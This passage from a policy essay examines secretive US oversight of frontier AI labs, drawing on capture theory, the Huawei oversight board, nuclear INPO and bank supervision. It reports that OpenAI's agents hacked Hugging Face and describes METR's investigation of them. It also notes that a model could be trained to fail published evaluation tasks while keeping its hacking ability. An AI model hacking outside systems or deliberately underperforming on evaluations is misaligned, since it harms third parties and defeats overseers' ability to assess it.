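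In mid-September the group narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, and that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries.

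| Records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security secrets, but only if officials have properly classified them, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) recently restated. In its letter, the government claims that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", but the official who spoke to Axios in August seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. The two positions may be compatible, since officials could have classified the document later, or it could mention the classified threshold. If it does mention the threshold,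 a judge might ask why the government can't remove those lines and release the rest. A judge might also ask whether everyone in the room on 4 August had a security clearance.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and here the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That choice is surprising because the Act protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share, whereas the framework is a set of procedures that the government wrote.

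Exemption 5 covers privileged material, including presidential communications, legal advice and officials' deliberations before a decision. It fits the draft executive order well but is harder to justify for the finished framework. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a request of his own, told Mitchell that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records". The government could answer that the framework is still evolving, but it had also announced that the framework was complete.

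Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, gives the government a much better argument for withholding the trusted partners' names. According to the index, officials derived those names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

The draft order is also the only record the government cites on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and it dates from nine days before the president signed the final version. The government can reasonably protect its lawyers' advice, but it could name the statute it relies on without revealing that advice. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

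### Should the threshold be secret?

Mitchell reports that officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. A fuller defence would argue that, if the details were published, adversaries would learn what the government measures and developers would tune their models to the test. It would also argue that labs are more candid when they can count on confidentiality. How convincing these arguments are depends on whether the government is withholding the threshold, the procedure or the list of trusted partners.

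The first claim is very strong for the benchmark's tasks. The NSA may base them on unpatched software flaws or on techniques that its own hackers use, and a foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from either. The second is also strong, because a developer that wanted to avoid the review could train a model to fail published tasks while keeping most of its hacking ability.

Whether to classify the score that a model must reach is harder to decide. A developer who knew the score could stop just short of it. An article in Tech Policy Press describes how this happens with thresholds based on computing power. A developer keeps the main training run below the threshold, then improves the model with methods that need less computing power, such as fine-tuning. But only developers can keep a model just under the score, and the order allows officials to share the assessments with them, so hiding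 the score from everyone else does not prevent this. Even a lab that never learns the score could estimate it by asking the NSA about several versions of a model and noting which ones qualify. The article proposes combining any threshold, published or classified, with other evaluations and incident reports, and letting officials update the criteria.

Candour has little to do with the threshold, because the threshold contains the government's information and not a lab's.

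Officials could still describe the benchmark in general terms while keeping its contents secret. They could list the kinds of hacking ability it measures and say how often they revise it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission discloses roughly this much about its mock attacks on nuclear plants.

### Should the procedure be secret?

The procedure covers who conducts the review, how long it lasts, whether and how a lab can appeal, and what happens if a lab declines to take part. An adversary gains very little from knowing most of this, and the 30-day limit is already public in the order. A few details deserve protection, such as the location of the secure environment and how its access controls work, and officials could put those in a classified annex.

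The risk of tuning is not a reason to keep the procedures secret either, because a regulator wants labs to adapt their behaviour to its procedures, and they can do so only if they know them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Mitchell that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works", though he accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the benchmark.

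The claim about candour supports keeping a lab's submissions secret, but not the rules that govern them. A lab will probably disclose more if officials promise to protect what it submits, much as Braithwaite's safety directors told inspectors more in private. Publishing that promise should make it more credible, because a lab could point to it if an official broke it.

The remaining argument for secrecy is that the framework is still changing. Officials who are learning how to test a new technology have some reason not to commit to their methods too soon, and publication would invite lobbying over every draft. But the largest labs commented on a draft anyway, so secrecy only stopped others from lobbying. The government could publish each version with a date and a warning that it may change. Scott's advice that regulators publish their enforcement policies is most useful when those policies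 change often.

### Should the trusted partners be secret?

The security argument is stronger here. A trusted partner can use a powerful model before the public can, and a bank or a water company may be easier to break into than an AI lab. The group that got into Mythos Preview used access that one of its members had as a contractor, which suggests how useful a list of outside organisations with access would be to a spy. Labs also have a commercial reason to keep their customer lists from competitors, and might share less with the government if it published them. The concern about tuning to a test doesn't apply, because there is no test.

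But secrecy also makes favouritism easy to hide. Early access to a strong model is valuable, so officials can use trusted-partner status as a reward. Protect Democracy's complaint raises the possibility that some companies or countries get access through undue influence. Outsiders also can't tell how the framework treats allies. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

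The government could immediately publish its criteria for choosing partners and the number of partners in each industry. A spy couldn't tell from this which company to attack, provided each industry had more than a few partners. The government could publish the names after the model's general release, when early access is no longer worth stealing, and leave out any partner that would still be in danger. Labs would lose some commercial privacy, but they could agree to the delayed publication before submitting their customer lists.

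## Capture and the outside watchdogs who cannot see the evidence

Officials who choose trusted partners in private could easily favour the companies they like. That would be a form of capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Ayres and Braithwaite took capture seriously because the conditions that make cooperation possible also encourage capture. Tit-for-tat works when a regulator and a firm expect to keep dealing with each other, inspectors can use their judgment, and both sides trust each other enough to talk frankly. But a firm can use the same long, friendly relationship to win an inspector over.

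Such relationships also make outright corruption easier. A firm and an inspector who meet every year can learn whether the other will keep a dishonest bargain, and the inspector can collect a bribe at each meeting. People who suspect police corruption therefore look first at the squads that deal with prostitution and illegal gambling, where officers meet the same offenders for years, rather than at burglary squads.

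The study of 96 Australian agencies found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms instead of prosecuting them under four conditions: they regulated few firms, those firms were all in one industry, the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and many inspectors came from the industry. This pattern fits healthy cooperation and capture equally well. Supervision of AI labs would probably meet all four conditions. CAISI has agreements with only five companies, few officials have both a clearance and the skill to inspect a lab, and many people with that skill have worked at one.

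The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors, limit their discretion, or have one agency regulate several industries. All of these make cooperation harder. Rotation would be especially difficult in lab security, because each new inspector would need a clearance and then months to learn the lab's systems.

### How much sympathy is too much?

To model capture, Ayres and Braithwaite started from an example by Scholz, in which an agency wants a firm to remove sulphur from its emissions. The table gives Scholz's figures for the sulphur removed and the firm's costs.

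| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

An agency that nobody has captured cares only about the tons. A captured agency also cares about the firm's costs. The model gives the firm's interests a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

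captured payoff = α × firm's payoff + (1 − α) × agency's original payoff

To put both payoffs on one scale, suppose $1 million is worth 25 tons. If the firm evades, an agency that looks away gives up 25 tons but saves the firm $2 million, or 50 tons. It will look away if 50α > 25(1 − α), that is, if α is above one third. If the firm cooperates, an agency that insists on every rule gains 25 tons but costs the firm an extra $2 million. By the same arithmetic, it will stop insisting once α is above one third.

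Some sympathy for firms is therefore useful, because it stops the agency from making wasteful demands of those already doing their best. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture". But with these figures, an agency sympathetic enough to be reasonable with honest firms is also sympathetic enough to excuse cheats. Other figures would separate these two thresholds of sympathy. Ayres and Braithwaite also hoped that a good professional culture could separate them, by making inspectors ashamed both of bullying honest firms and of excusing dishonest ones.

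In "Enlightened Regulatory Capture" (*Washington Law Review*, 2014), the legal scholar David Thaw argued that industry experts had improved the federal security rule for electronic health records. The rule requires hospitals and insurers to assess their own risks and choose suitable safeguards, so it does not become outdated as quickly as a list of approved technologies would.

Engineers at AI labs could probably improve rules on protecting model weights in the same way. However, officials published a draft of the health rule and invited public comment, so outsiders could judge whether the experts' advice served patients or only hospitals. Nobody outside the process can make that judgment about the changes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google suggested to the White House's unpublished framework.

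### Tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the friendly relationship and add a third party to watch it. Under tripartism, a public interest group gets three things:

- all the information that the regulator has
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate
- the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute the firm

Workplace safety is their simplest example. An elected union representative walks round the factory with the inspector, reads the inspection report and attends the meetings that follow. If the inspector lets a dangerous machine keep running, the representative can go to court to stop it. Most Australian states had recently moved towards this system when the book appeared.

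Tripartism makes capture more expensive. Suppose it costs a firm $500,000 to win over one watchdog, and lax regulation would save it $2 million. If the regulator were the only watchdog, the firm would come out $1.5 million ahead. If four interest groups are also watching, the firm must spend $2.5 million to win over all five, because any one of them can take it to court. Even that may not work, since members of a captured group can replace their leaders or start a new group, and some activists can't be bought. The term for this is "contestable guardianship", because a watchdog that neglects its job can lose its place to a rival.

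The third party can have its own stake in the outcome. The authors suggest that flour millers might be the best watchdog over a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high. For lab security, a good candidate might be an association of banks or electric utilities, since a foreign state could use a stolen model to attack its members.

### Do interest groups really prevent capture?

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991), an article version of the argument, describes the case as "purely theoretical". The early evidence was discouraging. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, which is very different from taking part in decisions. Poor enforcement may also have caused the complaints.

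Mark Seidenfeld, an administrative law scholar, argued in 2000 that this kind of collaboration would work only in limited circumstances. Interest groups have to find the staff and money to take part, and their leaders do not always want what their members want. An environmental group may attract more donations by fighting a company than by reaching a sensible agreement with it. Ayres and Braithwaite shared this worry and devoted several pages to the "zealous" interest group that attacks firms even when they are cooperating.

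They answered that groups become zealots largely because regulators shut them out. A group with no real power can offer its members only symbolic victories, while powerful groups, such as the Swedish trade union confederation, usually prefer cooperation because it gets results.

In Scholz's figures, the firm removes 25 more tons if a group forces strict enforcement, whether the firm was cooperating or evading. A group that can see what the firm is doing has a reason to hold back when the firm cooperates, because forcing strict enforcement would end the cooperation. If the group can't see this, it has no way to reward good behaviour, so it may as well force strict enforcement every time.

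### What classification takes away

Classification first cuts off outside watchdogs' access to information. A public interest group can read a classified NSA report only if its representative has a clearance and a need to know, and the government decides both. The gap between what officials and outsiders know may also be growing. On 9 October 2026 the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Officials will learn more from these reports, but outsiders won't unless somebody publishes them.

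The government could clear one representative of an outside group, such as the banks' association, to join the discussions. But the representative could not tell the banks what was said. If the lab won the representative over, the banks would not find out and would have no reason to choose someone else. A new group could not step in either, because its staff would have to wait for clearances from the same government they wanted to watch. The firm in the earlier example would then have to win over two watchdogs instead of five, and it would know who they were.

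Secrecy also makes it harder to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a secret surveillance programme. The Supreme Court threw out the case because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. The programme's secrecy made this almost impossible to show. A bank that suspected a lab of losing its model weights would have a similar problem. Even if a court agreed to hear the case, the government could claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security.

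Congress could still give a public interest group the right to read a lab's server logs, which are normally unclassified, under a confidentiality agreement. The group would not learn what only the intelligence agencies know, but it could check whether the lab had closed its contractors' accounts.

### Watchdogs with clearances

A person or body that already has access to the classified evidence would have to stand in for the public. To do this well, it would also need to be independent of both the agencies and the labs, and free to speak publicly.

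| Watchdog | What it can see | Whom it depends on | What it can say publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Whatever the agencies report or hand over on request | Agencies for evidence; voters and donors for office | That something is wrong, but seldom what |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their own agency's records | The president, who can dismiss them | Unclassified summaries |
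| Security-cleared advocates | The secret evidence in one court case | The government or court that appoints them | Criticism of the procedure, but not the evidence |
| Federally funded research centres | Whatever the sponsoring agency provides | The sponsoring agency | Whatever the sponsor allows |

The intelligence committees oversee spy agencies rather than technology companies, but they could ask the NSA what it knew about a theft and whom it told. Their main weakness is that members struggle to use what they learn. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.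 Wyden had access and was willing to criticise the agencies, but his warning had little effect because hardly anyone could understand it.

Both committees have procedures for releasing secrets over the government's objection. The House committee first used its procedure in 2018, to publish a memo by the Republican majority criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to the Trump campaign. That example gives little reason to expect the committees to use the power mainly to tell the public about poor security.

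An inspector general investigates waste, abuse and failure inside a government agency. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted interest groups to punish regulators who failed to punish firms, and an inspector general could do part of this. The NSA's inspector general could ask why an official had let a lab put off a repair for six months, and could publish an unclassified summary of the answer, but could not inspect the lab. The post is also insecure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

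Security-cleared advocates have a much narrower role. Since 1997, "special advocates" in Britain have been able to read the secret evidence in some national security cases and challenge it on behalf of a person who can't see it. Once they have read it, they need the court's permission to discuss the case with that person. In the United States, a 2015 law lets the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance appoint outside lawyers to argue points the government would rather not raise.

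A lab's regulator could use such an advocate to represent the public at a closed hearing. The British advocates have been fairly independent. In 2011 most of them publicly told the government that secret hearings were inherently unfair, although they made their living from such hearings. But an advocate can help only if there is a hearing, and there may never be one, because the current partnerships are voluntary and Executive Order 14409 creates no enforceable rights.

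### Research centres as assessors

Under the executive order, the NSA's director both helps set the classified standard for frontier models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more technical watchdog. The Defense Department would bring in federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. There are 42 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*.

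Such centres are well placed to get access, because the ones the federation names already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the Defense Department. They also have little reason to please the labs, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work and they don't depend on money from developers. The review would take longer and cost more, but the federation considers this manageable.

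These centres are much less independent of the government. Each must have a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors it. The Congressional Research Service describes this relationship as a source of objective advice, since the centre gets to know the agency's needs and can keep good staff. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre sponsored by the department would be criticising part of its own sponsor if it found fault with the NSA's decisions. Under the proposal, cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and if they ignored the assessor, it could not go to court.

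The proposal also concerns what models can do, not how well labs guard them, though the centres could probably assess both. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, publishes reports of software flaws. Its work shows that a defence-funded centre can criticise named products in public, at least when the evidence isn't classified.

### The Huawei board

Britain has shown that people with clearances can publish detailed criticism of a company's security. British telephone companies had bought a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and officials feared that the Chinese state could use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security experts could examine its products and source code. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but the staff were British nationals who had passed the government's highest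 level of vetting.

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded in 2014 by creating the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board, chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The board's other members came from government departments, British telephone companies and Huawei itself. Every year an accounting firm checked whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

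The first few reports were reassuring, but in 2018 the board said it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment. One reason was that the centre could not confirm that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. In 2019 the board said that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised the year before, and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence in the company's plan to fix them.

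The board backed this up with details. In the software for one mobile base station, the centre had found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A well-run company would keep one up-to-date copy, because engineers repairing a flaw in 70 places will probably miss some. Software engineers could see from this that Huawei's work was careless, but an attacker would still have had to work out which copies they could reach and how to exploit them. The centre gave the details of individual flaws privately to Huawei and the telephone companies.

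The board could therefore describe poor security habits without revealing how to break in. A similar board for an AI lab might report that the lab took an average of five months to close former contractors' accounts, but only after the lab had closed any that were still open. An annual report also solves the problem of timing, because a foreign intelligence service learns nothing from the date of a report that appears every summer.

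The telephone companies' seats on the board also mattered, because they were Huawei's customers and could buy from another supplier. The board seems to have avoided capture too, even though Huawei paid for the inspections and had members on it. This may have had more to do with Huawei than with the board's design, since British officials had little reason to protect a Chinese company. American officials, by contrast, often describe their country's AI labs as national assets.

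The board's reports gave the public a good account of the risk, but they were not enough by themselves to make Huawei reform or the government act. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improvements over five years, but in its 2020 report the board could still offer only limited assurance. In July of that year the government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It said new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its suppliers, which would make its products even harder to check.

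The evidence came from Huawei's own products and, as in the Microsoft case, did not depend on an intercept, so the board could publish it without exposing a source.

### Companies and allies as a check on secrecy

In "Secrecy Surrogates" (*Virginia Law Review*, 2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that Congress, the courts and whistleblowers do not check government secrecy well enough, and that technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies can help. These groups learn some of the government's secrets because it needs their cooperation, and they often have the expertise and the motive to object.

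Yahoo's fight against a surveillance order shows how this can work. In 2007 the company refused to hand over users' communications under a secret order and challenged it in the surveillance court. Yahoo lost but forced the government to defend the order before judges while the public did not know the order existed. The company had seen the order, could afford good lawyers and had customers who cared about their privacy.

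Deeks counts on companies to challenge secrecy, and a lab could do so if officials made an unreasonable demand of it. But when the government is supervising the lab's own security, the lab has no motive to expose what it knows. Suppose the NSA warns a lab about a flaw, the lab delays the repair, the NSA fails to follow up, and a spy steals the weights. The lab wants to hide its delay, and the NSA wants to hide both its source and its failure to follow up. Each can expose the other, but both are better off if neither does, so the lab helps the agency keep the secret.

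A rival lab might be a better surrogate. Ayres and Braithwaite thought competitors could sometimes watch a regulated firm, and a rival's cleared engineers would understand the evidence. But they would have a commercial reason to exaggerate problems, and labs with the same bad habits may prefer to leave each other alone.

Britain is the most obvious ally to fill the role. Its AI Security Institute tests leading American models before release under voluntary arrangements, and neither the American government nor the labs fund it. But it can only test the models it receives, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new ones first. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models. Anthropic had already released its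 Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations without giving it to the institute.

The White House dropped the request within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that labs could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times. The episode showed how easily the American government could shut out an independent tester. The request was informal, and at least one lab appears to have complied. Still, there is a reasonable case for letting a country repair its own systems before its allies see a powerful new hacking tool.

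### METR's investigation at OpenAI

An outside body can sometimes investigate a lab and publish the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

METR's access was good but limited. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, far more than they could read without AI help, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved or take data directly from OpenAI's systems, though OpenAI gave them more when they asked. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like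 this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it provided roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It also set the dates that the investigators could examine. The agreed questions left out what a security regulator would have most wanted to know: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had broken into its systems, and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

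METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its team knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions. This is close to the dilemma Ayres and Braithwaite described, with a nonprofit as the inspector.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. For example, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important undisclosed removals, and it stated that OpenAI had not. These terms were better than those METR had accepted for an earlier review of OpenAI's safety testing. METR (2025) disclosed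 that a nondisclosure agreement had required it to submit its post about that review for OpenAI's approval.

A government could use the statement about redactions in classified reviews, so that a cleared reviewer who can't publish the evidence could still tell the public whether the missing parts would change the conclusion. The reviewer would need a guaranteed right to enter the lab and to make that statement. METR got in because OpenAI invited it, while bank examiners don't need an invitation but rarely publish what they find.

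## Closed-door supervision in nuclear power and banking, and its use for AI labs

Bank examiners practise closed-door supervision. They inspect the same banks year after year and give their findings to the bank and the supervising agency, but not to the public. The argument for privacy is that it makes people franker. Inspectors whose reports will be published have to defend every sentence against the company's lawyers, so they tend to leave out criticism that is hard to prove, such as that the night shift is badly led. They can include it if only the managers will read the report. Firms also hide less from inspectors when reports are private, as Braithwaite saw in the mines, and an unpublished report is harder for thieves to get.

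A supervisor that keeps its criticism private gives up the pressure that customers, investors and voters could apply. Something else must make the firm act on the criticism, and someone must notice if the supervisor stops pressing. American nuclear operators found an unusually good substitute for public pressure. American bank supervisors had plenty of legal power but failed to use it in time in 2023.

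### The nuclear industry's private inspectorate

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made a similar mistake but caught it in time, and nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

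In December 1979 the utilities that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly so that plants would learn from each other's mistakes. All of them joined, about 55 companies. INPO also inspects the plants, roughly as follows:

1. About every two years, a team of around twenty people spends two weeks at a plant. Several of them are engineers and managers on loan from other utilities.
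2. The team watches people work, for example during a control room shift or a pump repair, and compares what it sees with INPO's own standards. INPO aims for excellence, while the law requires only adequate safety.
3. INPO discusses the findings with the plant's managers, then privately with the utility's chief executive. The utility replies with a list of changes, and the next team checks whether it made them.
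4. INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5, a practice it began in the mid-1980s.
5. Once a year, the utilities' chief executives meet behind closed doors, and INPO's president goes through the ratings by name.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, gives the annual meeting much of the credit. Most of these executives ran regional monopolies and had little to fear from their customers, but they minded looking incompetent in front of the only other people who fully understood their job. The meeting is still a form of shaming, though in front of about 55 people rather than the public.

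A bad rating also costs money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which pays for accident damage and for the electricity a utility must buy while its reactor is down. The insurer covers only INPO members and bases their premiums partly on their ratings.

INPO has no legal power over a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a utility, shut its reactor or revoke its licence. NRC inspectors may read INPO's evaluations, so the NRC knows most of what INPO has found, and the utilities are aware of this. The inspectors generally read the evaluations at the plant and don't take copies, because the public might then request them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had supplied voluntarily.

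### Peach Bottom

Rees's most instructive case is Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's evaluators criticised the plant privately for years, and INPO's leaders took the criticism to the company's top executives, with little result. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

The company drew up a recovery plan, but INPO thought the plan blamed the operators for problems that came from senior management. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. INPO also took its case to the board of directors. Within a few months the company's president and its chief executive were both leaving, and the plant restarted in 1989 under new management.

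INPO could criticize a company's leadership more bluntly than the NRC could. A regulator can order a company to keep its operators awake, but would find it very hard to tell a board that its chief executive is the problem, partly because it might have to prove this in a public hearing. Pate spoke for the rest of the industry and only had to convince the directors.

However, INPO's private criticism achieved little until the NRC closed Peach Bottom. The company then had to pay for replacement power every day, which gave its directors a strong reason to listen. The case is good evidence that private pressure can add to a public sanction, but it offers little support for using private pressure alone.

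### Did the plants become safer?

American reactors ran much better after 1980. The average reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times that year, but fewer than two times a year by the early 1990s. These automatic shutdowns are a safety response, so frequent ones mean that things keep going wrong. Reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent two decades later.

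It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, utilities spent heavily on new equipment, and owners had a financial reason to avoid unexpected shutdowns anyway. Since every utility joined INPO at about the same time, there are no non-members to compare them with. Johnson's study of workplace press releases could compare firms just above and just below a cutoff, but nobody outside the industry can do the same with INPO's ratings, because they are confidential. Rees's interviews and case histories are better at showing how the pressure worked than how much difference it made.

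INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years while INPO and the NRC inspected the plant.

A private inspectorate may also tempt the public one to do less. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from a group that campaigns against government misconduct, takes its title from a senior NRC official, who complained in 1987 that the commission had buckled to industry pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO chose its quotations to make a case against the NRC. But if the NRC did relax its oversight because INPO was watching, it weakened the threat of NRC action that made utilities listen to INPO.

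### Why utilities cared about each other's reactors

Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how nuclear executives saw their position after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. One badly run plant had brought new rules, long delays and public hostility on every utility with reactors, and a second accident might have closed the whole industry. Even the best-run utilities therefore had a selfish reason to worry about safety at the worst-run ones.

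It helped that there were only about 55 chief executives, few enough to fit in one room, and that they met often enough to remember who had promised what. They also agreed on what a good plant looked like, because many INPO staff and plant managers had served in the US Navy's famously strict nuclear programme.

Finally, the utilities did not compete. Each sold electricity in its own region at prices the state approved, so a company that lent its best engineers to inspect another utility's plant lost nothing if that utility improved.

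That last condition may matter less than it seems. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest in "Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety" (*American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, 2014) and found that safety improved after the sales. So competition did not destroy the system once it was running, though it might have prevented the utilities from building it. Power companies also sell the same product, and customers do not choose between them based on how they maintain their reactors.

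### How bank examiners escalate

Banks compete for customers, and they are inspected by government examiners rather than by each other. The examiners score each bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, its earnings, its access to cash, and its exposure to market changes. These scores and the reports behind them are confidential, and a banker who publishes them can face prosecution. The usual justification is that disclosure could cause a run. Depositors who learned that their bank had scored a 4 might all withdraw their money at once and bring down a bank that could have recovered.

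When a bank doesn't fix a problem, the examiners have a full range of stronger measures.

| Step | What the supervisor does | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Tells the bank to fix a weakness, immediately if it is serious | Bank and supervisor |
| Memorandum of understanding | Gets the board to agree in writing to a repair plan | Bank and supervisor |
| Formal order | Legally requires the bank to make changes | The public, in nearly all cases |
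| Penalties | Fines the bank or bans executives from banking | The public |
| Closure | Shuts the bank | The public |

This closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with private measures at the bottom and public ones at the top. Poor scores also have private consequences, such as higher deposit insurance premiums and trouble getting mergers approved. On paper, then, bank supervisors have nearly everything that responsive regulation requires.

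### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. Rising interest rates had cut the value of the bonds it held, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. The collapse was then the second-biggest bank failure in US history, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*.

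The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank, published a review of its own performance seven weeks later. It blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but also found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had done too little about the weaknesses they did identify.

Supervisors had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reported that the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, wrote that supervision of the bank "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures* cites the Government Accountability Office's finding that the Fed began work on an enforcement action in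 August 2022 and still hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed the following March. That action was to be a memorandum of understanding, so the public would not have heard of it even if the Fed had completed it on time.

The examiners had privately told the bank what was wrong, as the theory of closed-door supervision recommends, but nobody made it act. The review partly blamed a change in policy at the top of the Fed. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog quotes the review's conclusion that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy impeded effective supervision", in part by lowering standards. Outsiders can't easily detect a more lenient policy when its main effect is that private letters go unanswered for longer.

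Publicity might not have saved the bank. Its bond losses were already visible in its published accounts, and most depositors ignored them until the last week. If the Fed had published the 31 findings in 2022, depositors might have fled sooner, but the bank might also have raised capital or found a buyer while it was still worth something. The stronger criticism is that no outsider could ask the Fed why a bank with so many open findings had not received an order. The Fed was then publishing industry-wide figures on its findings twice a year, but an industry total cannot show that one bank has three times its share.

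Banking handles the aftermath of a failure well. Federal law requires an inspector general to examine the supervisor whenever a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum, and Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) followed in September. It recommended, among other things, guidance telling supervisors to assess forward-looking risks as well as the relevant financial indicators. With its own review, the Fed also released more than two dozen confidential documents, including supervisory letters and examination results, according to CCUL, a trade association for credit unions. A supervisor who expects this scrutiny after a failure has some reason to write firm letters beforehand and to follow them up.

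A bank failure is impossible to hide, but the theft of an AI model may leave no public sign, so a similar law for lab supervisors would need another trigger. It could require an inspector general to step in whenever the government concluded, even from classified evidence, that someone had stolen a lab's weights, or whenever a serious finding remained unresolved past a deadline.

### The Bank of England's test attacks

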